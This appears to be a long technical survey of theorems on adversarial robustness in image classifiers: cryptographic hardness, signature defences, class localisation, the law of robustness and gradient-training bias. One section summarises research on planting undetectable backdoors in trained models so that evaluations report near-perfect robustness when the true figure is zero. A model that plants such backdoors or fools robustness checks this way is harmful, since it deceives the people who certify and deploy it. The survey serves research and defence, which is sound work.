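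To get a robust classifier that runs fast but is hard to find, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used a generator built on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's outputs. The paper claims that this yields a fast classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs. Degwekar and colleagues dispute the claim because knowing the primes helps only if no bits of the output have changed. The classifier can undo a few flipped bits by trying every combination, but three flips in 3,072 bits already allow 4.8 billion combinations, and ten allow about 2×10²⁸. Whether any fast method can handle more flips is an open problem in number theory. Adding an error-correcting code repairs the construction.

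Degwekar and colleagues also have a task that does not use a plain label bit, a device that may seem contrived. The fragile signal is instead spread across the whole input. Class A consists of strings that satisfy a set of parity rules (for example, that bits 3, 8 and 20 contain an even number of ones), and class B consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. An ordinary learner can work out the rules by Gaussian elimination and produce new examples of both classes. Gaussian elimination fails once an adversary flips a few bits at random, and cryptographers believe that no fast method can replace it, an assumption known as learning parity with noise.

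This task, however, becomes hard only when the inputs are extremely long. In a string of 3,072 bits, the adversary flips about 6. A learner can pick about 385 bits at random. If the adversary flipped none of those bits, which happens nearly half the time, the learner can reconstruct the rest from the rules. For this simple method to need 2^80 attempts, the strings would have to be about 17 million bits long. The cipher task avoids this problem because a 128-bit key is already too long to find by brute force.

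### Whether natural images are like this

All these tasks are designed to be hard, and no result shows that the robust signal in photographs is hidden in a similar way. Bubeck and colleagues call proving hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis. They consider it particularly difficult because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

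The constructions with a plain label bit also show less about robustness than they first appear to. In the cipher task, as Degwekar and colleagues remark, the difficulty comes from the cipher, not from the changes to the input. The adversary only removes an easy clue, leaving the learner with a problem that was always hard. The corresponding claim for images would be that photographs are too hard to learn from once the fragile clues are gone.

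In the theorems, a fast learner does no better than chance. This extreme form of the claim is false for images, since the adversarially trained network of Schmidt and colleagues correctly classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%. Some of the robust signal in images is therefore learnable. The theorems don't establish whether the rest is hard to learn, because they treat any polynomial running time as fast and don't track how accuracy improves with computation.

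Degwekar and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, showing that a hard robust learning task can be used to build cryptography. Suppose a two-class task has a classifier that is right on at least 90% of inputs under every allowed change, but a fast adversary can change the inputs so that no classifier produced by a fast learner is right more than 60% of the time. Then one-way functions exist.

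The robust classifier can still tell the two classes apart after the adversary has changed them, so their distributions must be very different, even though no fast learner can distinguish them. A one-way function can be built from any such pair of distributions, by a standard result in cryptography. The proof does not depend on the exact figures of 90% and 60%. Under Degwekar and colleagues' more general condition, it would be enough that a robust classifier is right 95% of the time and that fast learners never exceed 90%.

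A hard task resembles public-key encryption if a learner can produce new examples of both classes, as in the parity task. In public-key encryption, anyone can send a secret message, but only the owner of a key can read it. To send a 0, the sender would take a new picture of a cat, let the adversary change it, and send the result. To send a 1, the sender would use a picture of a dog instead. Only someone with a robust classifier could read the message. A full encryption scheme would also need a way to create new tasks together with their robust classifiers, which isn't possible with naturally occurring tasks.

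Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image recognition contained a cipher. They therefore suggest, as an optimistic interpretation, that whenever a natural task has a robust classifier, a fast learning algorithm can find one, but researchers haven't discovered that algorithm yet. Bubeck and colleagues list this explanation fourth.

The inference is reasonable but far from a proof. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem does not produce a contradiction. It makes hard natural tasks seem unlikely only to the extent that finding cryptography in photographs would be surprising.

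The theorem also assumes a stronger adversary than the ones researchers use. A single adversary, working without access to the classifier, must defeat every fast learner with the same changes. Attacks on image networks usually compute the changes for one particular network. If the adversary may examine the classifier first, nobody knows how to derive a one-way function. For any time limit, a general argument gives one adversary that defeats all learners within that limit, but this adversary may need more time than the learners have, in which case the proof fails. Images could therefore be hard to classify robustly in the usual sense without yielding a one-way function.

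### When the attacker faces the hard problem

Computational limits also apply to the adversary. Shafahi and colleagues conceded that the adversarial examples in their theorem might be too hard to compute. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs tasks where adversarial examples are too hard to compute.

The construction starts with any task that has an accurate but fragile classifier and attaches a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The new classifier first checks the signature and, if it is valid, gives the same answer as the old one. Otherwise it gives no answer, which counts as a success for the defence in this setting.

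An adversary who changes the input must also supply a valid signature for the changed version, and no fast algorithm can forge one. An adversary with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one worked. The signature is short, so replacing it uses little of the perturbation budget. Adversarial examples therefore exist for as many inputs as before, but a fast adversary almost never finds them.

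The classifier needs the public key to check signatures, but a learner that sees only examples can get the key only from those examples. Garg and colleagues therefore give each input its own pair of keys and include the public key in the input. The adversary could then replace the public key with their own and sign with the matching private key. Encoding the public key with an error-correcting code prevents this, because turning one encoded key into another would take more changes than the adversary is allowed to make.

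They also build a task with two labels where the classifier must always answer. Fast adversaries almost never succeed against this classifier, while an adversary with unlimited time succeeds about half the time. They also prove a converse, that this kind of protection requires computational hardness. If the inputs are easy to generate and some classifier is safer against fast adversaries than against unlimited ones, then some problems whose solutions are easy to check must be hard to solve even in typical cases.

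Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, show that for some data, limiting the adversary to polynomial-time computation does not protect the classifier. Their result concerns inputs made of n independent parts, of which the adversary may change a limited number. The earlier concentration theorem proved only that about √n changes can turn nearly every input into one the classifier gets wrong. Their attack finds those changes in polynomial time, and it only needs to query the classifier and the true labelling and to draw new inputs.

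The fast attack requires a higher initial error rate than the existence theorem does. That rate must stay constant, or fall only very slowly, as n grows. A similar method gives a fast attack that poisons the training data. The adversary can choose the replacements as the examples arrive, without first seeing the whole training set.

The theorem behind the attack assumes that the parts of an input are independent, so it does not contradict the construction with signatures, where the signature depends on the rest of the input. The theorem doesn't apply to photographs either, because neighbouring pixels aren't independent. But photographs carry no signatures, and standard attacks easily find adversarial examples against current image networks. Hardness does not protect these networks, although Garg and colleagues suggest that certification methods could prove stronger guarantees if they considered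 only fast adversaries.

### Certifying a finished model

Computational hardness can also prevent someone who receives a trained classifier from checking whether it is robust. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider an ideal training method that always produces a perfectly robust classifier. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer could instead produce a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one.

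The theorem holds for every training method if the test is limited to submitting inputs and observing the answers. An evaluation that runs attacks and counts failures could then report a robust accuracy near 100% when the true figure is zero. If the test also has access to the network's weights and training data, the proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this stronger result extends to networks trained in the usual way.

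The theorem limits certification as well as attacks. A certification method must never approve a fragile classifier. If it cannot distinguish the fragile classifier from the robust one, it has to reject both, so it fails to certify a robust classifier.

Someone who trains their own model, with random numbers they trust, does not face this problem. For models from other sources, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a remedy that needs no test. The user runs the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. The averaged answer is stable under changes much smaller than the noise, whoever trained the classifier. But the user has to know roughly how large the adversary's changes can be, because more noise protects against larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

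## The case that real data permits robust classifiers

Theorems that every classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples seem to conflict with the robustness of human vision. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) tried to resolve this conflict by asking what data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They concluded that classes must occupy tiny regions of the input space, and that a robust classifier does exist if these regions are also far enough apart.

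### Localised distributions

A class is localised if nearly all of its members lie in a region of very small volume. More exactly, a distribution q over inputs with n numbers is localised with constants C, a and δ if there is a region S such that

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and volume of S ≤ C · exp(−an)

At most a share δ of the class lies outside S, and for fixed C and a, the volume of S shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Photographs plausibly have this property, since an image of random pixels almost never looks like a photograph. The 2023 paper called the property "concentration". *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) renamed it to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which depends on distances rather than volume.

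A localised class has a high maximum density. If that maximum grows fast enough with the dimension, Shafahi and colleagues' lower bound on robust error falls below zero and so doesn't rule out a robust classifier.

### Why a robust classifier needs a localised class

Pal and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. They assume that inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, at least 0.1 from its surface, that the ℓ2 budget ε is at most 0.1, and that a classifier has a robust error of at most δ.

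1. The robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class, say cats, has a robust error of at most δ.
2. Let A be the region that the classifier labels "cat", and let its core be the points of A that are at least ε from any other label. Every safe cat lies in the core, so the core contains at least 1 − δ of all cats.
3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality concerns the set E + F, which contains every sum of a point in E and a point in F. It states that vol(E + F)^(1/n) is at least vol(E)^(1/n) + vol(F)^(1/n). Take the core as E and a ball of radius ε as F. All the sums lie in A, so vol(A)^(1/n) is at least vol(core)^(1/n) + ε · vol(unit ball)^(1/n).
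4. The unit ball is at least as large as A, so the last term is at least ε · vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · vol(A), which is at most exp(−εn) · vol(A).

Cats are therefore localised, with *a* equal to the budget and *C* equal to the volume of *A*. If *K* classes are equally common, each has a robust error of at most *Kδ*, so all are localised, with *Kδ* in place of *δ*. For *n* = 3,072 and *ε* = 0.1, the core fills less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of *A*.

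Much of this result comes from the assumption about the surface. Inputs at least 0.1 away from the surface lie in a ball of radius 0.9, which has only 0.9ⁿ times the volume of the unit ball, so every class is localised regardless of the classifier. The existence of a robust classifier further implies only that the core is small compared with A, not just compared with the whole ball.

Without the assumption, classes can be much larger. Suppose cats fill the part of the unit ball more than 0.1 above the centre and dogs fill the part more than 0.1 below it. A classifier that divides the ball through its centre stays correct under every change of length 0.1. In 3,072 dimensions, each class fills about 14 billionths of the ball, far more than 10⁻¹⁴⁰. In the unit cube, classes need not be localised to be robust to changes of this size. If the first coordinate is above 0.6 for cats and below 0.4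 for dogs, each class can fill 40% of the cube in any dimension.

### Small regions that are too close

Localisation does not guarantee a robust classifier. If cats and dogs occupied the same tiny region, even ordinary classification would fail.

A robust classifier may also be impossible when the classes don't overlap. Suppose all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 0.1 inside the unit ball, with cats spread evenly over the upper half and dogs over the lower half. The sphere's surface has no volume, so both classes are as localised as possible, and a cut at the equator separates them without error. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem still applies to this sphere, with distances scaled down by a factor of ten. In 3,072 dimensions, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 can make any classifier fail on nearly every member of at least one class.

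If the two halves move 0.03 apart, a cut midway between them withstands every change of length 0.01. The classes still have zero volume, so the robustness comes from the distance between them. Localisation can increase while robustness gets worse. Scaling every input by 0.1 divides the volume of each class by 10ⁿ, but it also divides the distance between the classes by 10, while the adversary's budget stays the same.

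### Adding separation

Pal and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. Data is strongly localised with constants ε, δ and γ if each class has a region that contains at least 1 − δ of its members, and at most a share γ of its members lie within 2ε of another class's region. They prove that, for such data, some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ for the budget ε.

This classifier labels a point "cat" if it is within ε of the cat region and not within ε of any other class's region. It applies the same rule to the other classes, and any remaining points can have any label. If a cat lies in the cat region and more than 2ε from every other region, a change of length at most ε leaves it within ε of the cat region and more than ε from the others, so it keeps its label. At most a fraction δ + γ of cats fail these conditions.

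The proof never uses the volume of the regions, so the guarantee depends only on separation. The 2ε in the condition cannot be replaced with ε, though Pal and colleagues think a different classifier might allow it. If all cats are one picture and all dogs are another, 1.5ε away, the adversary can turn both into the picture halfway between them. Any label for that picture is wrong for one of the classes.

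One of the paper's examples puts cats within 0.1 of the north pole of a unit sphere, with distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The density of cats is infinite at the pole, so the earlier bound is uninformative. Dogs are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The paper puts the classifier's cut-off at the edge of the cat region, where changes of up to 0.05 can fool it on half of the cats. A cut-off 0.8 from the pole is far more robust, because nearly all dogs lie close to the equator, 1.57 from the pole. In 3,072 dimensions, this classifier resists every change shorter than 0.7 on more than 99.99% of each class. The dogs cover almost the entire sphere, so a robust classifier can exist even when one class is not localised.

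### A classifier for data near subspaces

The general theorem does not explain how to find the regions. Pal and colleagues develop a practical method for data near a union of low-dimensional linear subspaces, which are flat surfaces through the origin. Computer vision researchers have used this model for tasks such as grouping pictures of faces under changing light. Each class has its own subspace, and the training images lie exactly on these subspaces.

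The classifier tries to rebuild an input x as a weighted sum of a few training images s₁, s₂ and so on. It chooses the weights c that minimise

|c₁| + |c₂| + … + (λ/2) · ‖x − (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + …)‖²

The first part keeps most weights at zero, and λ sets the penalty for an inexact copy. This problem has an equivalent geometric form. Each training image s defines two parallel flat walls, s·d = −1 and s·d = 1, and the points d that lie between every such pair form an enclosure. The classifier finds the point in this enclosure nearest to λx. If that point lies on one or more walls, the classifier chooses the label by a vote among the training images that define those walls.

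In two dimensions, suppose the only training images are a cat at (1, 0) and a dog at (0, 1). The enclosure is a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. With λ = 2, the input (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1.8, 0.4), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.4). This point lies only on the cat's wall, so the classifier labels the input "cat". The nearest point also lies only on that wall for every other input whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the certificate is the guarantee that all these inputs get the same label.

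The certified region is a strip that extends to infinity in one direction. The adversary can add 100 to the first number without changing the label, but adding 0.3 to the second reaches the edge of the strip. In higher dimensions the region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, containing the inputs whose nearest point lies on the same set of walls. It extends to infinity in the direction of every training image that helps determine the label, so the adversary can add any positive amount of those images to the input without changing the label.

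Pal and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 1. Their subspace classifier correctly labelled about 97% of 100 test images. They compared it with randomised smoothing, which combines a network's answers on noisy copies of an input and certifies an ℓ2 ball around that input. Smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at a perturbation size of about 0.06. When they attacked the smoothed network with changes confined to the polyhedra, its measured accuracy fell below 10% at about 0.4. The subspace classifier kept its accuracy throughout.

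That comparison favours the subspace classifier by design, because no change within its polyhedra can alter its answer. The smoothing certificates also used only 100 noisy copies per image at 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified distance to about 1.5 times the noise level, however stable the network is. In the opposite test, an attack found changes outside the polyhedra that fooled the subspace classifier. Calculating the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside a polyhedron is impractical in high dimensions, so Pal and colleagues applied smoothing to their own classifier to get certificates for ℓ2 changes.

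Photographs fit the subspace model less well than digits do. For CIFAR-10, the researchers first used a network to convert each image into a list of features, then certified robustness to changes in those features. They left open whether small changes to the image could cause large changes in the features.

### Sparse changes and bell-shaped classes

The 2024 paper extends the theory to an adversary who may change only a few of an input's numbers, but by any amount. Pal and colleagues prove that if a classifier for inputs in the unit cube withstands k such changes with robust error δ, at least one class has all but a share δ of its members in a region of volume at most

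exp(−k²/n) / (1 − volume of A)

Here A is again the region with that class's label. This proof uses a result of Talagrand on concentration of measure and needs no gap at the edge of the cube, but the bound is weak for small k. For a 28 × 28 digit, 13 changes and a class assigned a tenth of the cube, it allows the region to fill 90% of the cube. Pal and colleagues infer that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is localised because people can still classify an image after a few pixels change. The inference is valid, but when only a few of tens of thousands of pixels change, the bound allows a region about as large as the cube.

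The theorem about separated regions carries over to any distance measure, and it inspired a classifier called Box-NN. Each class has a set of boxes, and each box sets a range for every number in the input. The distance from an input to a box is how many of the input's numbers fall outside their ranges, and the input gets the label of the nearest box. If the nearest box is at distance 10 and the nearest box of another class is at distance 40, changing fewer than 15 numbers cannot alter the label, because each change narrows the gap of 30 by at most 2.

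The boxes start around training images, and training adjusts their edges. On MNIST, Box-NN certified at least half of the test images against 13 changes, compared with 8 to 12 for four versions of earlier methods, which take votes over different subsets of pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the figure was 22, compared with 16 for the one earlier method tested. The voting methods certified more images when only a few changes were allowed, and Pal and colleagues report that boxes are hard to train on more complicated data.

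The regions in the general theorem are hard to find. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They use a pretrained network to turn images into features, and further training makes the features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. Each region is then an ellipsoid with a known formula, and the classifier picks the best-fitting one. They report 78.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, against 60.2% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

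This figure is less secure than a proven one because it depends on an estimate of how much the network can magnify small changes. If the estimate is too low, the certified distances are too long. The guarantee also weakens when the features don't quite follow the assumed distributions. By the paper's formula, a relative entropy of 0.1 between the true and assumed distributions lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 22 percentage points.

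### How defenders of inevitability can reply

In slides for the 2023 paper, Pal and colleagues describe the impossibility results as vacuous for natural data. Localisation makes bounds based on the density cap uninformative, but this does not prove that a robust classifier exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who measured strong localisation in image classes, draw this distinction and add that checking the stronger condition, which includes separation, is generally intractable for real images.

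Other impossibility proofs do not depend on volume. Fawzi and colleagues' smooth generator makes pictures from only 100 latent numbers, so the pictures fill no volume in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. Their theorem still limits the robustness of every classifier, because concentration of measure occurs in the latent space. Photographs could similarly lie on a low-dimensional surface and still be close to other classes along it. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem for classifiers with some error also applies to data without volume, as long as the data has concentration of measure.

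Defenders can also question whether the classes are far enough apart. The theorem by Pal and colleagues needs a gap of twice the budget between the regions. They argue that real classes are far enough apart because a small change to a picture of a dog does not turn it into a cat, but this relies on human judgement rather than measurement. If human vision is robust, then a robust classifier exists, and no theorem about localisation is needed to show it. Anyone who doubts that people would withstand the worst allowed changes would need measurements of the distances between real classes, because the theorem provides no independent evidence.

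Well-separated classes may still be hard to learn, as in the tasks with a plain label bit. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a robust classifier exists. For any number of examples, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs similar tasks that no learner can solve robustly from that many examples.

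## The case that model size and training are at fault

A robust classifier for photographs may exist, but current networks are not robust. Some theorems explain this by the size of the networks, and others by which network gradient training produces out of the many that fit the data equally well. Both kinds of theorem fit the last explanation on Bubeck and colleagues' list, that nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

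### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) ask how many parameters a function needs to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest change in output per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. If a network outputs 1 for an image of a cat and its cut-off is 0, changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of less than 1/L cannot alter the label, so a small L guarantees some robustness.

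Suppose there are n training examples with d numbers each, scaled so that a typical input has length 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and are partly random. The noise level is the average squared error that remains even for someone who knows the true relationship between inputs and labels. With enough data, a function can get well below this level on the training set only by fitting the noise. Let g be the amount by which it does so. As Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, restates the law, a function with p parameters that fits the data this closely must have, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

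L ≥ g · √(nd/p)

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are pure coin flips, +1 or −1.

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. If the data satisfies an isoperimetric inequality, the function's output at a random input is usually within about L/√d of its average. For d = 3,072 and L = 1, that is 0.018.
2. To fit the coin flips, the output has to be higher where the label is +1 and lower where it is −1. A function chosen before the coin flips can manage this only by luck. Ignoring constants, its chance of fitting them by a margin g is at most exp(−g²nd/L²).
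3. A class with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
4. One of these functions can be expected to succeed only if there are enough of them to make up for the tiny chance in step 2. So p must be at least about g²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5×10⁸. To fit pure-noise labels almost perfectly while keeping L near 1, a network would need on the order of 150 million parameters. With 10 million parameters, L would be at least about 3.9. Without the smoothness requirement, fitting the same labels takes only on the order of n parameters, or 50,000.

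A simple construction shows where the extra factor of d comes from. Among 50,000 random points on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, every pair is almost certainly more than 1.3 apart. A function can therefore have a separate bump of radius 0.65 around each point, upwards for +1 and downwards for −1. This function fits every label exactly and has an L of about 1.5. Specifying the centres of the bumps takes 3,072 numbers per example, or about 150 million in all. The law implies that no smooth function can fit the labels with far fewer parameters.

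The same construction also shows that a large, smooth model can be useless on new inputs, since the function is zero away from the training points. L also depends only on where the function is steepest, which may be far from any photograph. Peter mentions a result by von Berg and colleagues (2026) that limits the average distance to the decision boundary instead. For a classifier that fits n examples, this distance is at most a constant times p/(n√d), where p, the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class, is at least n.

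### How much depends on the noise and the data

The margin g can't exceed the noise level, so the law is weak for clean labels. If 1% of labels of +1 and −1 are flipped at random, the noise level is about 0.04, and the number of parameters needed for L = 1 falls from 150 million to about 240,000. With no noise, the law gives no bound. On the two concentric spheres, for example, a single cut-off on distance from the centre fits any number of examples.

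The constants matter too. Peter gives a version with every constant written out, though he did not try to make them small. For a network with 10 million parameters on data the size of CIFAR-10, this version guarantees only that L is at least about 0.004, even if the labels are pure noise. The figure of 150 million is therefore a rough guide to scale and has not been proven necessary.

The factor of d comes from the other assumption, isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang drop it in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For any data in a bounded region, and weights that are not enormous, their bound on L is proportional to √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p). They conclude that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, which for CIFAR-10 means about 50,000 instead of 150 million. They also prove a bound proportional to n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. For 50,000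 examples, n^(1/d) is 224 in two dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072, so this bound hardly matters for images.

Peter tries to keep the factor of d under weaker assumptions. He shows that the outputs in step 1 may have somewhat heavier tails than the bell curve, but the proof then requires p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, to be at most 61n. For CIFAR-10, this excludes networks with more than about 800,000 parameters, far below the size at which the law would allow a smooth fit. He proves that some such restriction is necessary, though perhaps a less strict one. He also extends the law to mixtures of different groups of data, where the bound depends on the average of the groups' isoperimetric constants instead of the worst.

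Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. Random-features models, which train only the last layer, are not robust at any size. Certain models that approximate a wide network by a linear function of its weights become robust once p reaches about nd.

### Smooth fitting and new inputs

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation, or whether a low robust error on the training set carries over to new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a short calculation. Suppose the noise level is 0.25 and a function has a squared error of 0.09 on the training set, so it is typically off by 0.3. An adversary with budget ε can move the function's output by at most Lε. If Lε is 0.1, the squared error on attacked training examples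 is at most (0.3 + 0.1)², or 0.16. On new examples the error is at least 0.25 even without an attack, because nobody can predict the noise. The robust error therefore rises by at least 0.25 − 0.16, or 0.09, between training and test data.

The guaranteed gap grows as L gets smaller, because a smoother function is harder to attack on its training examples but still can't predict the noise in new labels. So fitting noisy labels smoothly does not produce robust generalisation.

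More and colleagues then ask how complex a class of functions must be to produce such a gap. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. Adding an adversary at most doubles their bound on this complexity, so their lower limit on L is still proportional to n^(1/d), as in Wu, Huang and Zhang's result. When they consider only functions with small robust loss, the limit also depends on the perturbation budget.

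Hanneke and Shaeiri cite this work when they suggest that their voting method is a form of overparameterisation, because it combines many classifiers instead of enlarging one. They do not claim a formal equivalence.

### Tasks where small networks must be fragile

Network size can matter even without noisy labels. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) considers well-separated classes and networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged. A mildly overparameterised network can reach high robust accuracy on the training set. But in the worst case, robust accuracy on new inputs stays lower by a constant amount unless network size is exponential in the input dimension d.

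A counting argument makes such a result plausible. High-dimensional space can hold exponentially many points that are far apart. If 2^100 of them are labelled by coin flips, there are 2^(2^100) possible labellings. A network with p 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so getting every point right takes about 2^95 parameters for most labellings. Ordinary classification would still be trivial if each input also included a fragile number giving its label, as in the earlier examples.

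No learner could discover these coin flips from a realistic number of examples, so a lack of data would be as much of an obstacle as network size. Photographs are also far more regular than coin flips. Li and colleagues show that if the data lies on a k-dimensional surface, a network of size exponential in k is enough. The constants are unspecified, but the smaller exponent makes a huge difference, since e^20 is about 500 million and e^3,072 has more than 1,300 digits.

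Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs tasks that a simple classifier can solve accurately, even under random noise, but that no simple classifier can solve robustly. Robust classifiers for these tasks exist but must be more complex, exponentially so for some tasks. The black-and-white pixel task of Schmidt and colleagues is a mild case, since a linear classifier needs only an extra rounding step to become robust. Nakkiran also finds that simple classifiers can face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that the task itself does not impose.

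### Why gradient training can choose a fragile network

Training can produce a fragile network even when a robust network of the same size exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on points that are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random points in high dimension are.

Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network labels every training point correctly, the weights keep growing, but their proportions converge. Earlier work had shown that the limiting proportions satisfy the optimality conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights while giving every training point an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that on their data, every network that meets these conditions is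 fragile.

An exact example shows why small weights lead to fragility. The training set is 1,000 mutually perpendicular points of length 1, half positive and half negative. One network has one unit per class, whose weights are the sum of that class's points, and subtracts the negative unit's output from the positive unit's. Another has one unit per training point xᵢ, which computes 2xᵢ·x − 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative. Both networks output exactly 1 on the positive training points and −1 on the negative ones.

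| | One unit per class | One unit per training point |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 89 | 4,472 |
| Withstands every ℓ2 change shorter than | 0.032 | 0.5 |

The points are 1.41 apart, so the network with one unit per class fails at about 2% of that distance. The adversary adds a little of every negative point to the input and subtracts a little of every positive one. Each of the 1,000 contributions is tiny, but the two units respond to all of them, and the effects add up. In the other network, each unit's threshold blocks small contributions.

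Training favours the fragile network because sharing a unit among many points takes less total weight than giving each point its own. A unit that serves 500 perpendicular points needs a weight vector only about 22 times as long as a unit that serves one. More training points make the problem worse, because the change needed to fool the fragile network shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, while the robust network still withstands changes up to 0.5.

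However, the theorem covers only small training sets. If the points are random, their number can grow only roughly as fast as √d, so the theorem covers at most a few dozen points in the dimension of CIFAR-10.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to clustered data with nearly perpendicular cluster centres. Gradient flow again finds a two-layer network that labels new examples from the clusters correctly but is fragile, although a robust network exists. The length of the attack now depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of examples. The result also holds for highly overparameterised networks, so adding units does not remove this kind of fragility.

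### Changing the units or the labels

Min and Vidal (2024) reverse the result in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* by changing the network's units. They raise each ReLU unit's output to a power and rescale it so that doubling the unit's weights still doubles its output. Gradient flow on clustered data then leads to a network that is both accurate and robust.

In the example with 1,000 points, a unit shared by 500 points is only weakly aligned with each of them (the cosine is about 1/22). Cubing reduces its response to about 1/11,000, so the unit needs very large weights to compensate. The sum of squared weights for one class is then about 22,000 with a shared unit and 1,000 with separate units, so sharing no longer gives the smaller sum. The network with separate cubed units withstands every change shorter than 0.71, which is half the distance between two points, so no classifier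 can do better.

More detailed labels can have a similar effect. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent on clustered data tends to learn an average of the cluster centres. If each example is labelled with its cluster and not just its class, a two-layer network learns each centre separately, and the two-class classifier built from it is as robust as the data allows.

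These results show that fragility can come from the combination of training method, units and labels, even when neither the data nor the number of parameters makes it unavoidable. But nobody knows whether photographs form clusters like these, and the fragility theorems concern ordinary training, so they do not explain why adversarially trained networks still fail on many images.

### How much of the image space counts as a cat

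Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the problem in trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and change it step by step until the network's confidence in the class passes 90%.

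The dimension of the samples is estimated in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. For CIFAR-10-sized images, it ranges from 1, if all the variation is in one direction, to 3,072, if the images vary equally in every direction. The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distance to its closest neighbour with its distance to the second closest. These distances tend to be almost equal in high dimension. With limited samples this estimate is too low, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

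| | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

The ordinary network had 94.8% accuracy without attack and 0% under attack. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gave similar results. Its full-sized images consist of 150,528 numbers, and the participation ratio was above 135,000 both for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Photographs of scenes such as bedrooms had a ratio of about 20.

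Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly adversarially trained ones from RobustBench, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and it also varied by class. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the deer, dog and horse samples had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and a person could recognise the animals. The samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise and had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000. So a network can resist a fair number of attacks even with a very high dimension.

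Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes the fragility, because a region that fills most of image space comes close to every image. Their simplified model treats the region as a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a low value to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. The corresponding distance falls from about 22 to about 7, which is still 14 times the benchmark's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Higher dimension therefore reduces the distance in this model, but not to the scale of real adversarial examples.

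The correlation across networks is limited evidence that low dimension causes robustness, because the measured dimension partly depends on robustness itself. The search starts from random noise, which has a participation ratio of about 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples remain close to that noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the noise. Low dimension could therefore be a result of robustness rather than its cause, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension.

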